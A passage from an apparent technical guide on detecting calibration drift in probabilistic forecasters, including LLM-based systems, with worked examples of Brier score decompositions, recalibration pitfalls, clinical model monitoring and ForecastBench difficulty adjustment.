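No single calibration check is enough. Suppose two systems each assign a probability of 0.8 to 100 events and 0.2 to another 100. For the first system, 70% of the events given 0.8 and 10% of those given 0.2 happen, so its forecasts are too high throughout. For the second, 70% and 30% happen, so it is overconfident.

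| Check | Ideal value | Too high throughout | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events minus expected events | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Calibration intercept (slope fixed at 1) | 0 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| Spiegelhalter's z | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Spiegelhalter's z doesn't detect the first system's error at all, because the worse-than-expected scores on its 0.8 forecasts cancel the better-than-expected scores on its 0.2 forecasts. A count of events doesn't detect the second system's error. The ECE is positive for both systems but doesn't distinguish between them.

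### Sixty forecasts and twenty

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 60 questions, and 45 of them resolve as Yes. If the system were calibrated, we would expect 54 to resolve as Yes, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60\times0.9\times0.1}=2.32$. The shortfall of 9 is about 3.9 standard deviations. Spiegelhalter's z has the same magnitude here because all the forecasts are equal, and it is positive because the Brier score, 0.21, is worse than the expected 0.09.

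The normal approximation gives a shortfall this large a probability of 1 in 18,000. The exact binomial probability of 45 or fewer is higher, about 1 in 1,500, because the distribution is lopsided when $p$ is close to 1. The shortfall is still strong evidence of overconfidence.

Suppose the system has made only 20 such forecasts and 15 of the events happened. The frequency is again 75% and the ECE is 0.15. But the expected number of events is 18, with a standard deviation of 1.34, so $z$ is about 2.2, and the exact probability of 15 or fewer is 1 in 23. A developer who repeats the check every month will eventually see a result like this from a perfectly calibrated system.

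Both calculations, like the bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues, assume that the questions are independent, but forecasting questions often aren't. If the 60 questions were 12 groups of five, and all five in each group depended on the same election, the standard deviation would be 5.2 and the shortfall only 1.7 standard deviations. The exact probability would be 1 in 9. For an AI forecasting system, the independence assumption probably matters more than the choice of test.

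### Numeric forecasts

For some questions, the answer is a number, such as next month's inflation rate, and the system forecasts it with a probability distribution. The calibration check for these questions uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y$ is the outcome, the PIT is $F(y)$. Suppose a system's inflation forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the PIT is 0.89.

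If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, 20% below its 20th, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values, the forecast percentiles at which the outcomes fall, should therefore be flat. Weather services often forecast with an ensemble of simulated scenarios and plot the outcome's rank among them instead. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) explains how to read the histogram's shape. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, because outcomes land too often at or beyond their edges. A hump means the forecasts are too wide, and a triangle means they are consistently too high or too low. The paper tests for flatness with e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid when the test is repeated as outcomes arrive.

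Forecasts that are too narrow are quick to detect. If the true spread is twice the stated one and both distributions are normal, 52% of outcomes fall outside the forecast's 10th to 90th percentile range, instead of the expected 20%.

Detecting drift requires splitting the histogram by date. If forecasts were too low in spring and too high in autumn, the histograms for the two seasons slope in opposite directions and combine into a U shape. A developer who saw only the combined histogram would widen the forecasts, although the fault was a bias that had changed sign.

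### Where good calibration misleads

A system that always forecasts the base rate, like the daily 0.3 for rain, is perfectly calibrated, so a system whose forecasts move towards the base rate can seem to improve while becoming nearly useless. The overconfident system in the table, whose forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 come true 70% and 30% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.22. If an update makes it answer 0.5 to everything, its expected calibration error before sampling noise falls from 0.10 to zero, but its Brier score worsens to 0.25. Murphy's decomposition separates the gain in calibration from the lost ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

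Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.8 to 100 questions in spring and another 100 in autumn, and 90 of the spring questions resolve as Yes but only 70 of the autumn ones do. Over the year, 80% resolve as Yes, so the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration. Yet the share resolving as Yes fell by 20 percentage points between the seasons, about 3.5 standard errors of the difference. Errors can cancel across topics too, if the system is underconfident about politics and overconfident about economics. If the share of economics questions then rose, the system would suddenly appear less calibrated, even though it still answered each kind of question as before.

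Checking each topic and period separately leaves fewer forecasts per group and creates more chances of a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration for every combination of inputs as utopian. A practical compromise is to choose a few splits in advance, such as before and after each change of model.

### How hospitals track calibration

Medicine has the longest experience with calibration drift in models used for decisions. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

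Such drift can occur without affecting discrimination, so checking only whether a model ranks cases correctly can miss it. The same paper covers several models for kidney injury acquired in US veterans' hospitals, built on data from 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. Their c-statistic, the chance that a patient who suffers the injury has a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, stayed around 0.75. Yet all the models increasingly overestimated the risk, as the injury became less common (from 7.7% to 6.2% of patients) and the mix of patients changed.

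*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes the most developed monitoring method. It starts with a logistic calibration curve, like the fit above, and adjusts the curve slightly after each new outcome so that it follows recent cases. The gap between a prediction and the current curve estimates how miscalibrated that prediction is. An algorithm called adaptive windowing keeps a window of recent gaps and raises an alarm when the newer ones are clearly larger than the older ones. The test is one-sided, so improvements in calibration don't trigger it. After an alarm, the algorithm discards the older part of the window, and the recent cases that remain can be used to update the model.

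Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, applied this method to 1.74 million operations in veterans' hospitals. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. After each alarm, the system used a statistical test to choose the mildest adequate option: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a flexible curve. Over those ten years, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Four of these twelve recalibrations came in 2020, when the pandemic began.

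The updates kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy (the share of patients they classified correctly). The readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy. The study compared the updated models with unchanged ones, not with other alarm systems, so it can't show how many of the twelve recalibrations were necessary.

It provides a real case of drift that differs between groups. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women. Since men made up 91% of the cases, the overall figures mostly reflected the model's calibration for men, and recalibration helped them more.

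Other hospital studies suggest that frequent updating helps. In a simulation of admissions from a children's emergency department, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none. Weekly retraining lowered the ECE from 0.052 to 0.031 and the calibration intercept from 0.321 to 0.034, but improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.123 to 0.113. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration performed better than the alternatives and depended least on how much past data the developers used.

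Forecasters of world events can use the same methods, but they have much less data. The veterans' hospitals supplied about 160,000 cases a year, each with an outcome within 30 days. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of Covid-19 patients in New York, used a sliding window of 2,000 patients that advanced 500 patients at a time. An AI forecasting system with 100 resolved questions a quarter would need five years to fill a window of that size, and by then its developer would probably have replaced the underlying model several times.

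### Recalibration and a weight of zero

Developers usually fix poor calibration by refitting the last step of the system on recent outcomes. With few outcomes, they can refit only the intercept $b$ in Platt scaling, which shifts all the forecasts up or down. With more, they can also refit the slope $a$, or use the isotonic curve itself as the correction. Isotonic correction is risky in small samples. In the six-forecast example, it would change forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 to 1, and a single failure would then incur an infinite logarithmic penalty.

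Recalibration can also make forecasts worse by correcting for noise. If only 15 of 20 events forecast at 0.9 happen, a developer might change every 0.9 to 0.75. But if 0.9 was right and the shortfall was bad luck, the change worsens the expected Brier score on those questions from 0.09 to 0.11. A correction fitted to the earliest available outcomes may also be wrong for other questions, because those outcomes come from short-horizon questions and early Yes resolutions.

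Frequent recalibration makes drift harder to see in the final forecasts, since each refit removes part of it. The fitted values are then better evidence of drift. If $a$ falls from 1.73 to 1.0 over a year, the agents' own forecasts have become less underconfident, even if the system's published forecasts were calibrated throughout. Recalibration does not identify the cause, which might be a new model or a search tool that has stopped finding contrary evidence.

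A fitted correction can even cut a language model out of the forecast altogether. This happened to Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*. Each day, an LLM read up to 25 headlines and rated their importance for US stocks from 0 to 100. Mohanty wanted to know whether these ratings improved next-day risk forecasts for two stock-market funds, compared with forecasts based on option prices. One forecast was the probability of an unusually large price move, and the other was the expected variance. For the probability, the combined forecast $p'$ was

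$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+a+b\,\frac{s-50}{25},$$

where $p$ is the probability from option prices, $s$ is the LLM's rating, and $b$ had to lie between 0 and 5. The variance forecast had a similar weight. The fit on 250 trading days from 2022 set all four weights, two for each fund, to exactly zero.

Mohanty had already paid for ratings on 856 later dates, but they could not affect the result, because even changing a rating from 0 to 100 left the forecast unchanged. The measured improvement was exactly zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero. The test would have given this result however useful the ratings were, so the narrow interval is not precise evidence that the LLM adds nothing.

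The ban on negative weights caused the collapse. When Mohanty allowed them, all four weights were negative, perhaps because prices had already absorbed the news by the close of trading. The ratings then affected the forecasts but improved none of them on the later dates. A simple count of headlines, which cost almost nothing, improved one of the four forecasts and made two worse.

Mohanty proposes a check to run before collecting new data. It fits the correction, varies the LLM's answer over its plausible range, and measures the largest change in the final forecast. If that change is below a threshold fixed in advance, the planned test can't show whether the LLM is any good. The check would have saved only $16.17 in this case, but it could save a year of waiting for a system that forecasts events a year ahead.

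Giving the LLM a small weight causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a system averages log odds, with 95% of the weight on the market price and 5% on its LLM. If the market price is 0.60 and the LLM forecasts 0.90, the final forecast is 0.62. If the LLM deteriorates so badly that it forecasts 0.10 instead, the final forecast is still 0.57. The system's track record would barely change, so a developer has to record and score the LLM's raw forecasts separately to find out whether it has degraded.

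## Splitting a score into its parts

A calibration check misses lost information, while the Brier score registers it but mixes it with everything else. A worse score can mean that the probabilities no longer match the frequencies, that the system has become worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or that the outcomes were less predictable. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that splits the score along roughly these lines:

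$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{outcome uncertainty}$$

Murphy called the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. These names are still common, but "reliability" is easy to misread because a higher value is worse.

### Deriving the formula

We group the forecasts by their value. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, and a share $\bar o_k$ of its events happened. The share over all $N$ forecasts is the base rate, $\bar o$.

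*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has a short derivation that starts inside one group. A share $\bar o_k$ of the forecasts receives the penalty $(1-p_k)^2$ and the rest receive $p_k^2$, so the average penalty is

$$\bar o_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-\bar o_k)p_k^2=(p_k-\bar o_k)^2+\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k).$$

This is the identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, with an observed frequency in place of the true probability. Averaged over the groups, the squared gaps $(p_k-\bar o_k)^2$ give the miscalibration term. What remains is the variance of the outcomes within the groups. The total variance of the outcomes is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, and it equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them. Subtracting the part between groups gives

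$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, calculates the same terms from three scores: the score of the forecasts as issued, the score they would have had if every $p_k$ had been replaced with the observed $\bar o_k$, and the score of forecasting the base rate every time, which is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$. Miscalibration is the first score minus the second, or how much recalibration would have lowered the score. Discrimination is the third minus the second, or how far the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate.

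### Three quarters of one track record

Suppose a system makes 200 forecasts in each of three quarters and only ever uses the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| | Quarter A | Quarter B | Quarter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among forecasts of 0.1 | 10 of 100 | 4 of 40 | 22 of 100 |
| Events among forecasts of 0.5 | 20 of 40 | 60 of 120 | 20 of 40 |
| Events among forecasts of 0.9 | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 45 of 60 |
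| Base rate | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.435 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Discrimination | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.206 |

In Quarter A every frequency matches its forecast, so miscalibration is zero. Outcome uncertainty is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. The three groups lie 0.32, 0.08 and 0.48 from the base rate, so discrimination is

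$$\frac{100\times0.32^2+40\times0.08^2+60\times0.48^2}{200}=0.122.$$

(This equals the Brier score only by coincidence.) In Quarter B, 80 forecasts are 0.4 from the base rate and the other 120 equal it, so discrimination is 80 × 0.16 / 200 = 0.064.

The score worsened by 0.084 from Quarter A to Quarter C, and most of that, 0.068, is lost discrimination. Events given 0.1 and 0.9 used to happen 10% and 90% of the time, and now happen 22% and 75% of the time. This also makes the forecasts look badly miscalibrated. Of the events given 0.1, 22 happened where 10 were expected, which is four standard deviations too many. But the miscalibration term is (100 × 0.12² + 60 × 0.15²) / 200 = 0.014, so perfect recalibration would recover only a sixth of the loss. It would change the probabilities given to the two groups, but it can't restore the gap between how often their events happen.

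### What a change in each term suggests

Rising miscalibration suggests that the system's probabilities need to be mapped to new values. Applying a recalibration step fitted to an old model to a new one would cause this, and refitting that step should help. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can, in principle, always repair miscalibration but cannot improve discrimination.

Falling discrimination suggests that the forecasts carry less information about the outcomes. The search tool may have stopped finding useful articles, the model's knowledge may have become outdated, or the questions may have become harder. Better calibration can partly hide a loss of discrimination, as happened when an update made the overconfident system answer 0.5 to every question. Its miscalibration fell from 0.01 to zero, which improved the score, but its discrimination fell from 0.04 to zero, so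 the score worsened by 0.03 overall.

Outcome uncertainty depends only on the base rate, but a change in it can hide a change in the system. When peace agreements made conflict rarer, the expected score of the earlier system that forecast conflicts from troop movements improved from 0.120 to 0.085. Outcome uncertainty fell from 0.160 to 0.062, which outweighed a rise in miscalibration from zero to 0.031 and a fall in discrimination from 0.040 to 0.008. Discrimination fell even though troop movements preceded the same share of conflicts as before. It can never exceed outcome uncertainty, so it tends to shrink when events become rare. A fall in discrimination is therefore weak evidence of a worse forecaster when the base rate has also shifted a lot.

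### Two explanations of Quarter B

In Quarter B the system is still perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination has halved. It now gives a forecast of 0.5 on 120 questions, up from 40.

Perhaps the questions were harder. If nobody could have told from the public evidence how those 120 would resolve, 0.5 was the right forecast for each, and no forecaster could have expected a better score than 0.186.

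The forecaster may instead have been less informed. Suppose the quarter contained 80 questions with a true probability of 0.1, 40 with 0.5 and 80 with 0.9. A well-informed system would have had an expected score of 0.122, the same as in Quarter A. But this system's search tool failed on half of the 0.1 questions and half of the 0.9 questions, and it forecast 0.5 for those as well as for the 40 real toss-ups. Its 120 forecasts of 0.5 then cover 40 unlikely events, 40 toss-ups and 40 likely events, of which 4 + 20 + 36 = 60 happen. The system also makes 40 forecasts of 0.1, for which 4 events happen, and 40 forecasts of 0.9, for which 36 happen.

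Both explanations produce exactly the counts in the table, so no statistic computed from forecasts and outcomes alone can distinguish between them. The name "outcome uncertainty" makes this easy to overlook. The term measures how evenly the outcomes split between Yes and No. It is 0.25 when half of the outcomes are Yes, whether the forecasts were about 200 coin flips or 200 questions with obvious answers.

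More information has to come from outside, for instance from a reference forecast of the same questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for forecasting agents, subtract an agent's Brier score from that of the market price. Both faced the same outcomes, so outcome uncertainty cancels:

$$\text{BS}_{\text{market}}-\text{BS}_{\text{agent}}=(\text{DSC}_{\text{agent}}-\text{DSC}_{\text{market}})+(\text{MCB}_{\text{market}}-\text{MCB}_{\text{agent}})$$

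DSC is discrimination and MCB is miscalibration. In the simulation, one artificial agent beat the market mainly through better discrimination (DSC of 0.065 against 0.058), and another with almost the same score did so mainly through better calibration (MCB of 0.005 against 0.008).

### Estimating the terms from real forecasts

Real systems rarely use only three probabilities, and one that averages several agents may never give the same number twice. Each group then contains a single question, with a frequency of 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that in this case miscalibration equals the entire Brier score and discrimination equals outcome uncertainty, however good the forecasts are.

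The usual solution is to group neighbouring forecasts into bins, but the result then depends on which bins are chosen. In the earlier example, 16 of the 20 forecasts of 0.58 came true, as did 8 of the 20 forecasts of 0.62. The Brier score for all 40 forecasts is 0.248.

| Grouping | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bins | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
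| One common bin | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.248 |

When different forecast probabilities share a bin, the three classic terms no longer add up to the score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that the missing part is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. For 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the sum of the three terms was up to 25% higher than the true score when there were few bins. Stephenson and colleagues prefer to count the missing part towards discrimination, while Siegert's version, which works with differences between scores, includes it in miscalibration.

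The choice of bins can decide a study's conclusion. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) set a rule in advance for when to attribute an improvement in the Brier score to recalibration rather than to the content of the notices available to the forecaster. Miscalibration fell by 0.0000538 and discrimination rose by 0.0000518, so the rule attributing the improvement to recalibration applied by a margin of 0.000002. The binning errors were about 20 to 40 times that margin, and with 20 equally filled bins the rule no longer applied. The paper concludes that the decomposition could not separate the two explanations on this data.

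Small groups cause a different error: they inflate the miscalibration term, as small samples inflate the ECE. With the forecasts of Quarter A, a perfectly calibrated system's miscalibration would average 0.002, and with a quarter as many forecasts 0.009. According to Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, the standard formula overestimates miscalibration and underestimates outcome uncertainty, while discrimination can err either way. They show that no unbiased decomposition exists, but they offer one with smaller biases. For miscalibration, it subtracts

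$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$$

over all groups with at least two forecasts. This lowers Quarter C's miscalibration from 0.014 to 0.011. Quarter A's becomes −0.002, which is impossible for a squared distance and simply means that there is no sign of miscalibration.

The correction doesn't reduce the effect of luck, which is the larger problem. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 track records of 250 forecasts each, with a true miscalibration of 0.034. On average, the standard estimate was 0.003 too high and the corrected one 0.001 too low, but both had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across track records. A change of 0.01 in estimated miscalibration between two quarters with 250 forecasts each is therefore weak evidence of drift.

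Decomposing past scores also overstates how much recalibration could improve them, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes. In Quarter C, the best score recalibration could achieve appears to be 0.192, but only because the new labels of 0.22 and 0.75 come from the same outcomes used to judge them.

### The isotonic version

Isotonic regression, which draws reliability diagrams without hand-picked bins, can also decompose a score without them. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis and colleagues take Siegert's three scores and use the isotonic curve for the recalibrated forecasts. The terms always add up to the score and are never negative. If the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises, as in Quarters A to C, the terms equal Murphy's. Where it does fall, as between forecasts of 0.58 and 0.62, the method treats the reversal as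 noise and doesn't count it as discrimination.

Choosing between two rain forecasts for Niamey by their Brier scores would have meant rejecting the better-informed one. Over 86 days, the European weather centre's ensemble scored 0.266 and a reference forecast built from past rainfall frequencies scored 0.234. Outcome uncertainty was 0.244, so always forecasting the base rate would also have beaten the ensemble. But the ensemble had the higher discrimination, 0.044 against 0.032, and it scored worse only because its miscalibration was 0.066. If both were recalibrated, the ensemble would have scored 0.200 and the reference forecast 0.212, though 86 days are few for fitting a recalibration curve.

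### The logarithmic counterpart

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. For the logarithmic score, entropy replaces the variance of the outcomes, and relative entropy replaces the squared distance:

$$H(a)=-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a),\qquad D(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

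$$\text{Log score}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}D(\bar o_k\,\|\,p_k)-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}D(\bar o_k\,\|\,\bar o)+H(\bar o)$$

| | Quarter A | Quarter B | Quarter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Discrimination | 0.282 | 0.147 | 0.114 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.680 | 0.693 | 0.685 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.399 | 0.546 | 0.629 |

Discrimination here is the mutual information between forecasts and outcomes, the average amount by which a forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Dividing by ln 2 converts it from nats to bits. In Quarter A, a reader who knew only the base rate faced 0.98 bits of uncertainty per question, and the forecasts reduced that by 0.41 bits. In Quarter C, they reduced uncertainty by 0.16 bits.

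The terms of the logarithmic score, like the score itself, are sensitive near 0% and 100%. Suppose a system gives 0.3% to a large group of events, of which 3% happen. Its Brier miscalibration is 0.0007, or 2.5% of the group's Brier outcome uncertainty. Its logarithmic miscalibration is 0.042, or 32% of the group's logarithmic outcome uncertainty. Anyone monitoring forecasts of unlikely disasters would probably want the logarithmic terms, despite the risk of an infinite penalty.

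Computing both versions provides another check on an update. Bröcker shows that if one system is better informed than another, meaning that adding random noise to its forecasts could reproduce the other's, its discrimination is at least as high under every proper score. In the second explanation of Quarter B, the system with a working search tool is better informed in this sense, because the broken tool only adds noise to what a working one would have found. So if an update raises discrimination on one score and lowers it on the other for the same questions, and the difference is too large to be chance, neither system is better informed than the other in this sense. The new system has probably gained information on some questions and lost it on others.

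### When the questions are not all of one kind

Murphy's formula comes from weather forecasting, where every question is whether it will rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, argue that it does not carry over to a mixture of questions about elections, stock prices and epidemics. The share of rainy days is a meaningful base rate, but the share of Yes answers among unrelated questions depends on how the questions were worded.

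Rewording questions can change the terms even when the system stays the same. If the 60 questions in Quarter A that received 0.9 are reversed, so that "Will the minister stay?" becomes "Will the minister resign?", the forecasts become 0.1 and 6 of the 60 events happen. The Brier score is still 0.122, but the base rate falls from 0.42 to 0.18, outcome uncertainty from 0.244 to 0.148, and discrimination from 0.122 to 0.026. A company that changed how it words questions could therefore mistake the drop in discrimination for a change in the system.

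Merkle and Hartman's remedy has two parts, the first of which is to weight the forecasts in the decomposition. Their data came from a geopolitical tournament that the American intelligence agency IARPA sponsored. Systems updated their forecasts daily, so questions that stayed open for months would have dominated a plain average. To count each of the $J$ questions equally, Merkle and Hartman give each forecast on a question open for $n_j$ days the weight $1/(J n_j)$. In Murphy's formula, the total weight of the forecasts in a group replaces $n_k/N$, and weighted frequencies replace $\bar o_k$ and $\bar o$. The algebra holds for any weights that add up to one, so a developer could also choose weights that hold the shares of topics and horizons constant.

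The other part removes the effect of arbitrary wording. A computer shuffles the answer options of every question at random, decomposes the score, and averages the terms over many shuffles. For yes-or-no questions, this means reversing a random half of them. The base rate then tends towards 0.5 however the questions were worded, and Merkle and Hartman call this base rate artificial. Quarter A's discrimination becomes about 0.128 and Quarter B's stays at 0.064, both with an outcome uncertainty of 0.25.

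They tried this on four systems that had each forecast the same 76 questions. On their scale, which adds up the errors over all answer options, System 1 had the best discrimination (0.607) but also the worst miscalibration (0.198) and the worst score (0.353). System 2 had the best score (0.320) without leading on either term. It led System 3 in discrimination by 0.024, hardly more than the change of about 0.02 in System 2's terms when the forecasts were rounded to the nearest 0.05 instead of 0.1. The published intervals come from the shuffling, so they show how much the labels matter but don't account for luck in the 76 outcomes.

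Shuffling can hide a bias, which matters when looking for drift. The earlier system's forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 were both too high, coming true 70% and 10% of the time. Reversing half the questions makes these two errors cancel, so the 0.8s come true 80% of the time on average and the bias disappears from the miscalibration term. Where the answers have a natural direction, it seems better to keep it, and Merkle and Hartman mention coding each question by whether the status quo holds. Their method also requires all systems to answer the same questions, but two successive quarters of a track record never contain the same ones.

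Mixed topics can also inflate discrimination. Suppose a system answers 0.9 to every question about whether an incumbent will win and 0.1 to every question about whether a coup will happen. If these frequencies are right and the topics are equally common, its discrimination is 0.16, even though it can't distinguish one coup threat from another. Siegert's version can avoid this problem by using each topic's own base rate as the comparison forecast, or any other forecast that would be easily available without the system. Siegert tested the choice of comparison on 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a relative of the Brier score for numeric forecasts. Discrimination was 0.079 when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer, which captures the warming trend.

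### Language models' scores, taken apart

Li, Li and Cong (2026) report the largest recent decomposition for language models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They tested six models without search tools on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, they compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024, whose answers could have been in its training data, with questions that resolved from mid-2025 on.

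| | By end of 2024 | From mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

If the model had been remembering answers to the older questions, one would expect both its discrimination and its overall score to be worse on the newer ones. Discrimination did fall, by 0.014, but the score improved because better calibration and a more lopsided set of outcomes more than offset the fall. The model's advantage over always forecasting the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the two periods have different questions and their 95% intervals overlap for both miscalibration and discrimination.

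Two confidence measures can also have similar calibration but very different discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of measuring how sure a model is of its answers, using questions that were not about future events. The expected calibration error was 0.036 for confidence the model stated in words and 0.043 for a behavioural measure based on how far its answers agreed. These errors were not statistically distinguishable, but the behavioural measure had more than twice the discrimination. The pooled calibration errors came from somewhat different sets of questions for each measure.

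Murphy's terms don't show whether a system with low discrimination lacks information or has it but blurs it with random variation between runs. The distinction matters because averaging more runs reduces noise but can't supply missing facts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) therefore separated bias, information and noise in the forecasts of models trained with different scoring rules as the reward. Similar improvements in the Brier score had different sources. With the logarithmic score, a comparatively large share of the improvement came from less noise. Training on the spherical score, another proper rule, made the forecasts noisier, which offset part of the gains from less bias and more information. These estimates assume that normal distributions underlie the forecasts, and the improvement they imply differs from the observed one by roughly one to two percent of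 the untrained model's Brier score.

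## Telling a worse forecaster from harder questions

In Quarter B the system's Brier score worsened from 0.122 to 0.186. A developer could not tell from the forecasts and outcomes alone whether the questions had become harder or the system's search tool had failed. To find out, the developer has to hold difficulty fixed, either by comparing the system with another forecast of the same questions, such as a market price, or by running an old, unchanged system alongside the current one. The developer can also run a replay test, in which the system forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only information from before a chosen date.

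### Subtracting a reference forecast

Suppose a well-informed market matched the system's score of 0.122 in Quarter A. If the questions then became harder for everyone, the market would also score 0.186 in Quarter B, and the gap between them would stay at zero. If the system's search tool had failed instead, the market would still score 0.122, and the system would trail it by 0.064.

Comparing a forecaster with a reference only helps if the reference also does worse on hard questions. The baseline score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast with chance, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. That reference is the same however hard the question is, so a run of hard questions lowers the baseline score even of a forecaster who is as good as ever.

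ForecastBench has two methods for estimating difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced them through the benchmark's code and data. On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier penalty of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If $b_{ij}$ is forecaster $i$'s penalty on question $j$, $m_j$ is that price and $o_j$ is the outcome, the adjusted score over $n_i$ questions is

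$$s_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j\left(b_{ij}-\gamma_j\right),\qquad \gamma_j=(m_j-o_j)^2.$$

A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It fits a two-way fixed effects model,

$$b_{ij}=\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

in which each forecaster has a constant level of error $\alpha_i$, each question has a constant difficulty $\gamma_j$, and the rest is noise. This makes it possible to compare forecasters who never answered the same question. Suppose systems A and B score 0.10 and 0.14 in spring, and systems B and C score 0.18 and 0.12 in autumn. B's score rose by 0.04, so the model concludes that the autumn questions were harder by 0.04. C would then have scored 0.08 in spring, better than A.

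The conclusion depends on B having stayed equally good. If 0.03 of the rise came from B's training data going out of date, the questions were only 0.01 harder, and C would have scored 0.11 in spring, worse than A. ForecastBench limits this error by excluding models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This can't remove the error entirely, because a model's training data also goes out of date during the first year.

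The estimates also change as new forecasts and outcomes arrive. Dominus compared the published difficulty values for 2,987 market questions over five days in August 2026. None of the values changed on the tournament leaderboard, which uses market prices, but all of them changed on the baseline leaderboard for bare models, which applies the two-way model to market questions too. An old system's adjusted score on the baseline leaderboard can therefore change on a day when none of its own questions resolve.

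Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the rank correlation with forecasters' true ability was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score and 0.64 for the plain one. The adjustment helps only when forecasters answered different questions. As *Beyond Brier* points out, it subtracts the same amount from everyone's penalty on a question, so it can't change the ranking of systems that all answered the same set. Two periods of a track record never share a set, so the adjustment matters for detecting drift.

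### How an unchanged forecaster lost 4.7 points

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Yet their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between 9 April and 10 August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts.

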